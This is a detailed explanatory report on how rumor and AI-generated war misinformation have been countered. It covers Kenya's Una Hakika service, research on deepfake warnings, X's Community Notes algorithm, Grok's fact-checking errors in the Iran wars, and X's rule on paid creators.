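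### Text messages in the Tana Delta

Una Hakika, the most carefully designed successor to the rumor clinics, operated in the Tana Delta, a rural part of Kenya. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian nonprofit that works to prevent mass atrocities, started the service in October 2013 and gave it a name that is Swahili for "Are you sure?" Between August 2012 and January 2013, massacres between the Orma, who mostly herd cattle, and the Pokomo, who mostly farm, had killed about 170 people in the delta. The area had no radio station or newspaper of its own, and people in some villages knew almost nothing about neighboring villages within sight.

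*Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015) describes how the rumor-checking service worked. Residents reported rumors by text message, by phone or through one of 200 trained volunteers. Staff decided how urgent each rumor was, mainly by whether it could lead to violence. They checked it with whoever was likely to know, such as the police, a local organization or subscribers in the area, using more than one source where they could. They then sent back what they found.

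For potentially inflammatory stories, staff replied only to places where people had already reported the rumor. If residents of village A reported a false story that someone had attacked village B, staff would tell subscribers in A that it was false. They would not tell those in village C, who might never have heard the rumor and might remember only the part about an attack. This answers the Office of War Information's main objection to the rumor clinics, that their newspaper columns repeated rumors to everyone, because text messages can be sent only to people who already know the rumor.

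When an inflammatory rumor turned out to be true, staff sometimes delayed the answer so that tempers could cool, and explained the context, for example that a fight had been a personal quarrel unrelated to ethnicity. The delay might prevent a revenge attack, but it also left people without news for longer, and a service known for holding back bad news could lose its subscribers' trust.

By late 2015 Una Hakika had 1,591 subscribers, about one in 15 adults in the area with a mobile phone, and had carried out 369 investigations in two years. The project surveyed 12 villages in January 2014 and again in September 2015. In the second survey, 10.2 percent of people named it as their most trusted source of information, behind radio and television but just ahead of village meetings. People said news from neighboring villages and the rest of the county reached them three to four days sooner. Compared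 with the first survey, 8.8 percent fewer people had heard questionable information in the past year, and 6.8 percent more had tried to check it.

These changes are consistent with the theory that better news reduces rumor, but the study's design can't show that Una Hakika caused them. The project had no comparison group of villages without the service. In some villages, chiefs called a meeting and the interviewers questioned whoever volunteered, so the sample was not random. The second sample was larger because Una Hakika had become popular, which suggests that people who liked it were more willing to take part. Boyd and colleagues warn against treating the trends as proof of cause, but elsewhere in the report they write that the service had a "tangible effect" on the spread of misinformation.

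The effect on violence is just as uncertain. Killings between the two groups fell sharply, but the last massacre took place nine months before the service began, and the government had sent in a large security force. Smaller clashes continued, and in August 2015 residents found six bodies they believed were connected to fighting between farmers and herders. The best evidence of trust, which doesn't rely on interviews, is that when gunmen attacked a police station in July 2014, residents told Una Hakika several hours before they told the authorities.

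Later versions of the service grew much larger. Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *The Sentinel Project Case Study 1* (2025) reports more than 27,000 subscribers for the 2020 to 2022 funding period and describes the project as successfully completed, but these results measure reach, not impact. The same funder reviewed work against misinformation in conflicts in 2024, and its *Learnings from the Sentinel Project* lists better evaluation of impact among the field's remaining needs.

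### What the remedies had in common

No remedy here has the evidence that a new medicine would need. Prompt, candid news from a trusted source has the best support, because the Pearl Harbor survey, the British morale reports and the Kenyan surveys all favor it despite their different weaknesses. Direct refutation comes next, but its support is one comparison in Syracuse, which may only show who liked reading the column. The OWI's ban on repeating rumors and its list of accusations rest on plausible reasoning. The rumor control centers clearly met a demand for information, but nobody showed that they calmed a riot. Official silencing is the only remedy that the government using it declared a failure.

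The more promising remedies also depended on circumstances their organizers didn't create. In the 1940s most people got their news from a few newspapers and radio stations, so a correction had a good chance of reaching someone who had heard the rumor. The political scientist Dannagal Goldthwaite Young told Smithsonian magazine that strong gatekeepers then controlled access to information. Una Hakika had a similar advantage because hardly anyone else supplied local news in the delta.

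People also had to trust whoever was giving the answer. The telephone lines in American cities failed to reach many Black residents, who did not trust them however accurate the operators were. Una Hakika and the independent center in Los Angeles worked hard to win trust before they had anything to correct.

Rumors also moved slowly enough for someone to check them. The Herald could answer a Monday rumor the following Sunday. In August 2015 a rumor about a missing fisherman took five days to cross the Tana Delta, and by the fifth day the authorities had found his body and used Una Hakika to tell people what had happened. The service carried out 369 investigations in two years, or about seven every two weeks. In the first two weeks of the Iran war, the New York Times alone identified more than 110 fake images and videos.

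## Do corrections work against AI-generated war content?

The rumor clinics printed rumors to refute them, while the Office of War Information (OWI) warned that this would spread them. The results of later psychological studies mostly support the clinics. Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim, even when they repeat it.

The results for AI-generated war videos are less encouraging. People who are warned that a video is fake are still partly influenced by it. Most of the doubtful posts researchers have examined on X never got a visible correction, and those that did usually got it after most of the sharing was over.

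### Does repeating a rumor spread it?

Corrections generally reduce the influence of a false claim but seldom eliminate it, according to *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. People keep using the claim in their reasoning after reading that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

The OWI feared a worse outcome, now called backfire, in which a correction leaves people believing the claim more than before. Loyalty could cause this if people who like a claim defend it harder when someone attacks it. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that an early study by Nyhan and Reifler found some cases among people whose politics favored the claim. Familiarity could also cause it, since repeated claims seem truer. A reader of the Boston Herald's column might forget the word FACT and remember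 only the rumor.

Researchers have struggled to find evidence that corrections backfire by making false claims more familiar. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested the case that still seemed risky, in which a correction introduces a claim to people who have never heard it. Those people did not believe the claim more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* also concluded that repeating a false claim in a retraction does no harm.

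The same study found that corrections work about as well when researchers measure belief indirectly, from the conclusions people draw. Participants find it harder to please the experimenter that way, so the result reduces one doubt about the wartime survey in Syracuse, where regular readers of the rumor column may have known which answer the researchers wanted.

The OWI was closer to the truth when it warned that denying only some rumors helps the rest. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warning labels on some false headlines made unlabeled headlines seem more accurate. In a war where most fakes carry no label, labeling a few could therefore make the others more believable.

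These experiments follow one claim at a time, so they can't test the OWI's objection that people replace a refuted hate rumor with another that expresses the same hatred.

### When the claim is a video

Believing a written rumor requires trusting its source, but a video seems to let people see events for themselves. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can disregard a video once they know it is fake.

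In the first two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment had 275 participants. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others a deepfake of the same scene. A control group saw a version with the confession drowned out by slot machine noise, and gave an average rating of −0.29.

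| Warning shown before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed most of the deepfake's effect, but not all. Someone who knew the only evidence was fake should have answered close to 0. In the first experiment, 52 people watched the deepfake after a specific warning and agreed that it was fake. Twenty-eight of them still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

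The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a newer AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Among viewers who got no warning, 87.5 percent thought she was guilty based on the video, compared with 56 percent of those who were warned.

The results could have another explanation. Carter is fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story, just as viewers don't decide a film character is innocent because the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out this kind of effect. They also had no group that read the confession as text, so the experiments don't show that a video confession is harder to correct than a written one.

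*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result in two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Everyone read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. Warned viewers thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also learned that the supposed witness had convictions for fraud. Even combined with a warning, this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

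In these experiments the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. A line of text under a post is much easier to miss, so warnings on social media probably have less effect.

Spearing and colleagues attribute the lingering influence to a gap in people's understanding. If people learn that the politician wasn't driving but not who was, they fall back on the answer they already have. A correction should therefore explain what happened, and the Herald's clinic could sometimes do this. Readers told only that no nurses drowned would still wonder where the story came from, so a better correction adds that a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal.

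This may make some war fakes easier to correct than a fake confession. A note about the burning aircraft carrier can link to film of the ship at sea the next day. But nobody can film a private conversation that never took place, so a fake recording like the one of General al-Burhan is likely to keep more of its effect after a correction. None of the experiments used war videos, so this is a guess from the theory. Deepfakes do seem to cause politicians lasting damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which fact-checks failed to undo all the harm to the candidate in the video.

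The table also shows that warnings make real evidence less convincing. The general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the real video's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, although it made viewers no more likely to say the video was fake. When the researchers falsely called the real video a deepfake, many viewers believed them. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. If a platform put one on every post about Iran, it would help discredit the real photographs from Minab along with the fakes.

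### Labels on war posts

Many platforms label AI-generated content without indicating whether it is misleading. Viewers can learn from such a label how a war picture was made, but they mainly want to know whether the event happened.

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) summarizes experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues on labels for misleading posts. Labels about how the content was made and labels about its potential to mislead both reduced belief in the posts, but a label that mentioned only AI hardly changed people's willingness to like or share them.

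Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labeling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. People also doubted true claims more when the illustration was labeled as AI-generated. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study with a similar pattern for scientific information. In war, viewers who learn to look for AI labels may therefore put more trust in unlabeled recycled footage, such as a clip of an old explosion in Syria.

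In a LeeYouk study published in November 2026, fifteen viewers browsed a mock social media feed with nine posts about the war between the United States and Iran. Three posts had AI-generated images, three had real images altered with AI, and three had untouched photographs. Most of the AI posts came with a statement from the supposed creator about how and why they had used AI, and software flagged the others.

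Viewers could approve of a disclosure without trusting the image. For an image of a hypothetical airstrike, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.4 out of 5 and their trust in the image's authenticity at about 2.5. That is sensible, since disclosing that an image was made up gives viewers no reason to believe the airstrike happened. One viewer wrote, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", even when the publisher admits it.

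Another 15 people played the part of magazine editors and filled in the disclosures. They had full descriptions of what had been done to each picture, but they still disagreed about how to classify it. For the fully generated airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation" and two chose "visual enhancement", which sounds like a minor edit. One person chose "audio cleanup" for all three pictures, though none had sound. These people had no reason to deceive anyone, so disclosures by hurried or dishonest posters are likely to be worse.

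The study was small and used an imaginary situation. No group saw the same posts without disclosures, so it can't show how much a disclosure changed anyone's mind.

### How a Community Note gets shown

Members of X's program who have rated enough notes accurately can write their own, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

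To decide whether raters who usually disagree support a note, an algorithm tries to explain every rating as the sum of four parts:

rating ≈ average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from how they have rated other notes, and in practice this estimate closely follows political leaning. If a note's good ratings come mostly from one side, the algorithm attributes them to the note's slant and counts only the remaining support as helpfulness.

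Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. The first is rated helpful by 72 of 80 raters on the left, but only 2 of 20 on the right. The second is rated helpful by 30 of 50 raters on each side. A simple vote would favor the first note, 74 to 60. The algorithm favors the second because support for it doesn't depend on politics.

A note also needs many ratings to move its helpfulness score, which the algorithm starts near zero (Li and Bakker 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). Until then the note stays hidden under the status "Needs More Ratings". A note that one side likes and the other rejects also keeps that status, even if most of its raters approve.

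The procedure makes it hard for one party to take over the system, which is one of the things the OWI feared would happen with local rumor campaigns. But in a war, a note that debunks a picture of a destroyed American radar also contradicts one side's account of who is winning. People who hope the picture is real may give the note low ratings, which can keep it hidden.

X also displays only notes that call a post misleading, so people browsing the site don't see the notes contributors write to confirm that a post is accurate. A note defending the photograph of the Minab graves can therefore appear under a post that calls it AI-generated, but not under the photograph itself. Wack and Warren found 2,981 confirming notes on posts that users had questioned in early 2026.

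### Eleven displayed notes out of 49

Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator checked how this worked in the Iran war by examining the notes published by 2 March, its third day (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026, *Briefing*).

| | Posts | Share of posts | Views | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X displayed a note | 11 | 22% | 36 million | 43% |
| Contributors proposed notes, but X displayed none | 38 | 78% | 47 million | 57% |

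All 49 posts contained AI-generated pictures or videos about the war without an honest label. They included videos of destruction in Dubai and images of the corpse of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The posts with displayed notes averaged about 3.3 million views and the others about 1.2 million, so the system did better on more popular fakes. That is useful because corrections on popular posts reach more people, but it may happen simply because those posts attract more raters.

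The 43 percent doesn't measure the share of views that came with a correction, because many people would have seen each video before its note appeared. The sample also includes only posts with a proposed note, so it leaves out fakes that no contributor noticed. On the other hand, raters may have approved some of the 38 hidden notes later. Brookings, looking at a longer period, found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling.

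Professional fact-checkers contributed more than the name "Community Notes" suggests, since 21 of the 49 notes cited a fact-checking website.

### What a note does, and when

The most careful estimate of a note's effect comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them.

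Posts with notes differ from posts without them in popularity and much else, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. For each post with a note, the researchers therefore combined several posts without one into a "synthetic control" whose views, likes and reposts had grown in the same way until the note appeared. Any later difference between the post and its control is probably due to the note.

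In the 48 hours after they appeared, notes cut new reposts by 46.1 percent, new likes by 44.1 percent and new views by 13.5 percent. But over each post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6 percent. The two repost figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts a post would have received without a note had already happened when the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
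|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Each row covers a quarter of the posts with notes, so half of the notes took longer than about 23 hours to appear. A note that appeared on the second day still discouraged people from sharing the post, but by then most people who would share it had already done so.

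The results for pictures are more hopeful. Notes cut later reposts of posts with a single image by 50.7 percent, compared with 37.9 percent for posts with only text, and notes that flagged altered media were among the most effective. A claim that a picture is fake may be easier to grasp than a dispute about statistics. Slaughter and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the type of post caused the differences.

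Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Chuai and colleagues found in one analysis that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61 percent on average, but found no effect on engagement in a later one. Wirtschafter and Majumder found that users gained followers and likes after a note. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes make authors more likely to delete a misleading post but also bring angrier replies. Slaughter and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight than a comparison of raw totals because it accounts for each post's earlier growth, but it measures sharing, not belief, and dates from 2023.

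X has since sped up the system and begun automatically attaching a note to other posts that contain the same image. The Herald's clinic had no equivalent because it could not follow a rumor from one bar to the next. Image matching relies on people copying pictures exactly, so it should work less well if producers can easily make a slightly different video for each post.

### Notes written by AI

If AI can produce fakes faster than volunteers can check them, perhaps it can write the corrections too. X began allowing AI to write corrective notes in 2025. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) calculated in an earlier *Briefing* that, by early February 2026, AI was writing about 23 percent of the notes X displayed.

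R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compares 31,464 AI-written notes with human ones from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human notes. For notes on war and conflict, the shares were 13.2 and 7.1 percent, respectively. R Street is a think tank that opposes government rules on content moderation, so it has an interest in showing that a private system works, but anyone can check its figures against X's public data.

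The comparison probably makes the AI writers look better than they are, because they can write only about posts that enough users have already flagged. Li and Bakker partly avoided this problem by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and center all gave the AI notes higher ratings on average. But X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, because the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. The human rate is twice the one in R Street's data, so it seems easier for both humans and AI to write successful notes about flagged posts.

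On posts about AI-generated content, the AI writer had little or no advantage. Li and Bakker suggest it does best on subjects with well-established sources, such as medicine. A new video of an explosion has no such source until a journalist or investigator examines it.

AI writers don't make corrections faster. Half of the notes that reached a verdict took more than about six hours, whether a person or an AI wrote them, because human volunteers still have to rate them. R Street calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings per displayed note, compared with 908 for human writers, so AI uses raters' time more efficiently. But raters never reached a verdict on most notes of either kind. R Street also proposes using AI raters, which would be faster but would sacrifice the human agreement that gives a note its authority.

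### Asking Grok

Many users reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and X's chatbot Grok answers publicly. In Wack and Warren's sample from January and February 2026, Grok typically answered in about a minute. When a note was displayed on a questioned post, it typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question.

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Grok's answers during the first days of the June 2025 war. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and dared people to ask Grok. Users asked 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

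Before a Community Note appeared, Grok said in 31 percent of its replies that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. In other replies, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Sometimes it confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. If each reply had an independent 31 percent chance of calling the video real, two people who asked would have received conflicting answers about 43 percent of the time. Readers of the Herald all got the same answer, though they might have doubted it.

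The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 p.m., and by 2:40 Grok was citing the note. Grok used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Its accuracy improved once it could draw on the slower note system, although some of its replies still called the video real.

Another error documented in the same study is harder to fix. Grok's replies to users described a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv as apparently genuine and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported accurately on the fighting, but they had not reported that the video was real. A true report that missiles hit a city makes fake pictures of the damage more plausible to both people and chatbots.

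Other tests of Grok are more favorable but provide little evidence about war videos. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 percent), though their frequent disagreement makes this a loose standard. In Wack and Warren's own data, only 5 percent of the answered questions were about whether an image or video was authentic, and their sample ends on the day the Iran war began. Brookings reports that during that war Grok flagged videos of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumors about where he was.

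Unlike the notes, Grok can publicly label a post as true. Of the questioned posts that it rated true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Wack and Warren checked a sample of its verdicts with a different AI system, which agreed with about four in five. If the verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that people doubted enough to ask about were accurate. Like the notes, the rumor clinics were not much help to people who doubted accurate information, because the clinics existed to refute rumors.

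### Compared with the rumor clinic

| | Speed | Coverage | Who sees the claim repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald rumor clinic | Up to a week | Rumors that readers sent in and editors chose | Every reader of the column |
| Community Notes | Usually hours, sometimes days | 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about | People already looking at the post |
| Grok | About a minute | Almost any post that someone asks about | People reading the replies |
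| AI labels | Immediate, if the poster or platform adds one | Only content that someone discloses or software detects | Nobody, because the label doesn't address the claim |

Community Notes solve most of the problem that worried the OWI, because the correction appears under the false post and almost everyone who reads it has already seen the claim. Late notes are an exception. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that posts whose notes took more than 47 hours to arrive gained 13.6 percent more new views and 27 percent more new replies than they would have without a note. A late note can evidently draw people to a fading post. New likes and reposts still fell, so the extra visitors seem to have come to look or argue more than to agree.

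Coverage has hardly improved since 1942. Among the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren studied, 84.4 percent had no note, displayed or hidden. *Asking Grok* (2026) found notes on only 7,745 of 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about. Some of the posts without notes were jokes or accurate posts that needed no correction, but notes are rare enough that the effect Pennycook and colleagues found, in which people take the lack of a warning as a sign of truth, could apply to many posts.

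The evidence on trust is better. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* reviews research in which people, whatever their politics, trusted a note more than a bare warning that fact-checkers had disputed a post. A note gives its reasons, as the Herald's column did. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (Heuer, 2025) cites studies in which corrections from friends worked better than corrections from strangers, and another in which people corrected by a human-looking bot went on to share less trustworthy sources than before. The Herald's factory posters and volunteer listeners gave its answers a local connection that neither a note nor a chatbot has.

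People also choose where to get facts checked. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. The Syracuse researchers had the same problem with their newspaper column, which reached only people who chose to read it. If supporters and opponents of a war take their questions to different chatbots, each chatbot will mostly correct one side.

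## Can better information, payment rules or marking of AI files reduce the flood?

Corrections to a war video usually come after most of the sharing is over, but some remedies can work earlier. Governments and news organizations can give people reliable news, or warn them about a particular fake, before many people believe a false claim. Platforms can stop paying people who post fakes. AI companies can mark the files their tools produce so viewers can check where a picture came from.

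Reliable news was the standard wartime answer to rumor, and it still depends on people trusting whoever supplies it. Cutting payments and marking AI files are mostly new responses. X's payment rule probably makes undisclosed AI war videos less profitable, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it made them rarer. Marks can prove that AI made or altered a picture, but an unmarked picture may also be AI-made or altered.

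### The warning before the Zelensky video

On 2 March 2022, a week into the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications warned on Facebook that Russia might release a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering. In the warning, quoted by The Decoder, the centre said the video would be made with machine learning and that such videos were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

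Ukraine's military intelligence agency repeated the warning more mockingly, writing that Ukrainians had "already stocked up on popcorn" to watch the Russian "masterpiece" (Balachuk, *Intelligence*, 2022). The agency also described how software can animate a photograph and imitate a voice, and said its own staff had used an app to turn themselves into James Bond.

A deepfake of Zelensky announcing a surrender appeared on 16 March 2022. Hackers put a still from it on the website of the television station Ukraine 24 and ran a summary along the bottom of a live broadcast, while the video circulated on Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. According to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022), Zelensky posted a video denying the surrender minutes after the station reported the hack. Meta and YouTube removed copies of the fake.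 DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) found that the file on Telegram was two hours old when a pro-Kremlin channel posted it, so Zelensky's side was working about as fast as the forgers.

The fake failed quickly, but it's hard to say how much the warning contributed, because other things worked against the fake at the same time. Zelensky was famous enough that his denial spread widely, the platforms acted promptly, and the forgery was poor, with a face that didn't match the body. Samuel Bendett, who tracks Russian defense technology, told Wired that a more professional video, released early in a more successful advance on Kyiv, could have caused a lot of confusion.

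None of the tweets that Twomey and colleagues studied were in Ukrainian or Russian, the languages of most people the fake was meant to fool. To measure the warning's effect, someone would have needed to survey Ukrainians who saw the video and compare how many believed it among those who had already heard the warning and those who had not. None of these accounts reports such a survey.

Zelensky also had an advantage that few governments have when they deny a rumor. Only he could announce his surrender, so a video of him refusing to surrender was enough to disprove the rumor. When President Roosevelt denied the rumors about Pearl Harbor, listeners had to take his word for how many ships had been lost.

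The warning broke the Office of War Information (OWI) rule against repeating rumors, since it described a surrender that nobody had yet announced. Judging by Ecker and colleagues' experiment on corrections, this did little harm. A bigger problem is that the agency that issued the warning told people to disbelieve any similar statement, saying that Ukraine would never surrender. If Zelensky had later ordered troops in one city to lay down their arms to save their lives, some might have ignored him, much as some people in Tehran distrusted genuine strike warnings in 2025.

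A warning this specific also requires knowing what the enemy is about to do. Ukraine could prepare its public for one video, but nobody could have predicted every fake that spread in the first weeks of the Iran war. A government could reasonably have warned, though, that pictures of a burning aircraft carrier were likely.

### When a government cuts off the news

Iran's government has done nearly the opposite of what the OWI advised. Tuquero reports that the government has shut down the internet during unrest and given access only to people with favorable things to say. On 10 March 2026, during the war, a government spokesperson said that connections would go to "those who can carry our voice further".

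The basic law of rumor implies that an internet shutdown should increase rumor. A shutdown also cuts off the people who could correct a false claim. In June 2025, residents posted their own footage of the first explosions in Tehran, so people didn't need old pictures to see what was happening. During a shutdown, residents can't post such footage, which leaves people abroad without it too.

Iranians who lost their connections had to rely on the government's version of events, according to Tuquero's article, which draws on experts and includes no survey of Iranians. But people can rely on a version without believing it. The man in Sattar Khan still feared the clerics more than the bombers after the June 2025 blackout. Without other information, he seems to have judged events by what he already thought of his rulers, though his post alone doesn't show how common this was.

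Information warfare analyst Tal Hagin told AFP that public satellite imagery had been a way around censorship in countries like Iran, but that "disinformation agents" now exploit it. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Arab News, 2026), which carries the AFP report, describes accounts that pose as independent investigators and undermine the real ones.

Genuine satellite pictures can still settle a claim. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, images circulated that supposedly showed the civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor used its own pictures to show that those images were fake. In the Iran war, Vantor's restrictions on pictures of American and allied bases made such checks harder, though the restrictions may have protected soldiers, as wartime censors protected ships in harbor.

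### Why a distrusted denial changes little

More official news doesn't help if people expect the government to deny everything. In the invented example below, listeners at first think a rumor of a lost battle is as likely to be true as false.

| | Candid government | Government that denies nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it denies a false rumor | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that it denies a true rumor | 5% | 90% |
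| **Chance that a rumor is true after a denial** | **5%** | **49%** |

The candid government's denial almost ends the rumor. The other government's denial lowers listeners' belief in the rumor only from 50 percent to 49, because that government would probably have said the same thing if the battle had been lost. Repeating the denial every evening would add nothing. The government could become believable only by admitting some losses, which is why wartime advocates of candid news wanted bad news in the headlines.

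Governments on several sides of the recent wars have weakened their own denials by sharing unreliable footage. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Israel's Foreign Ministry shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged likely to be AI-generated, although Israel really had attacked the prison. Twomey and colleagues note that in the first days of the invasion, Ukraine's defense ministry tweeted a video game clip as footage of a heroic fighter pilot, the "Ghost of Kyiv". Soon afterward, other Ukrainian officials warned the public about Russian fakes.

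A denial also needs a speaker who is free to make it. Sam Gregory of WITNESS compared Zelensky's case with a 2021 video from Myanmar, in which a detained former minister seemed to say he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. His face and voice seemed distorted, so many people suspected a deepfake. Technical analysis didn't settle the question, and the minister was not free to settle it himself.

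### X's rule on paid creators

On 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the Iran war, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that creators who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days. A second violation would end their payments permanently. In the announcement, reproduced by 404 Media (2026), Bier said X would find violations through Community Notes and through metadata or "other signals" from AI tools.

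This was X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI, and Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls it notably narrow. The rule did not cover much of the false material circulating that week. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) found that a video supposedly showing an Iranian strike on the CIA's headquarters in Dubai showed a 2015 fire in an apartment building in another city. The table applies the rule to some real posts.

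| Post | Does X's March rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A paid creator's AI video of American prisoners, with no disclosure | Yes |
| The same video with a disclosure | No |
| The Tehran Times' fake satellite picture | No, because it isn't a video |
| The 2015 fire, presented as an Iranian strike | No, because the video is real |
| Any AI war video from an account that X doesn't pay | No, because there are no payments to stop |

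X doesn't delete a video for breaking the rule, either. The punishment falls only on the account's income.

If X enforces the rule, it should eventually catch people who post dozens of fakes a week, even if it misses most individual fakes. Silverman and Mantzarlis expect X to ignore notes that never reach "helpful" status, and only 22 percent of the fakes in their sample had a displayed note. But an account can be caught if any one of its fakes gets a displayed note. If each post had an independent 22 percent chance of getting one, an account would have only about an 8 percent chance of posting ten fakes without being caught. The real chance per post is lower, because the sample left out fakes on which nobody had proposed a note. At 5 percent per post, about 60 percent of accounts would avoid a displayed note after ten fakes, but only about 8 percent would after fifty.

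Late notes are also less of a problem for payments than for sharing. A note that appears on the second day comes after most reposts, but X pays creators every two weeks, so it can still withhold payment.

The calculation fails if people can switch to a new account. ThePrint's *Deluge of AI-generated Iran war videos from Pakistan* (2026) reports that Bier's team found one man in Pakistan managing 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All the accounts were hacked, and he had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began. Other accounts run from Pakistan posed as "IDF Girl", a supporter of the other side. Bier said these were "just broke people" chasing creator payments. The presence of accounts on both sides fits that explanation, but X also has a reason to prefer it to admitting that a government had used its platform.

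### Did the rule work?

Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war and that creators did not seem to have been put off by X's policy. One premium account's AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel got more views than Bier's announcement. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost their payments, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026).

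The most detailed later evidence is ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). From 28 February to 27 March, ISD tracked two coordinated networks on X, of 23 and 18 accounts, whose posts drew about 1.14 billion views. Many of the accounts had bought X Premium in February or March, and X's feed was recommending them to ISD's analysts. The accounts posted unlabeled AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed American jets, which received millions of views.

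The billion views include views of posts that weren't AI fakes. The larger network's most popular post, for example, was about which countries' ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. ISD couldn't tell whether the networks were posting for money or for a cause, and people who post for a cause have little reason to care about lost payments. The study covered only three days before the rule, so it can't show whether fakes became less common afterward. It does show that accounts could still reach huge audiences with unlabeled AI war videos while X was supposedly cracking down.

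One of the networks' most viewed posts, with more than 11 million views, showed an AI-generated missile attack on Tel Aviv. It carried an AI label, so it did not break the rule.

X removed many of these accounts, although ISD doesn't know whether X had noticed that they were working together. Removal may have done more than the payment rule could. One account, "Times of Iran News", which had changed its name 69 times, drew about 40 percent of the smaller network's views before X took it down.

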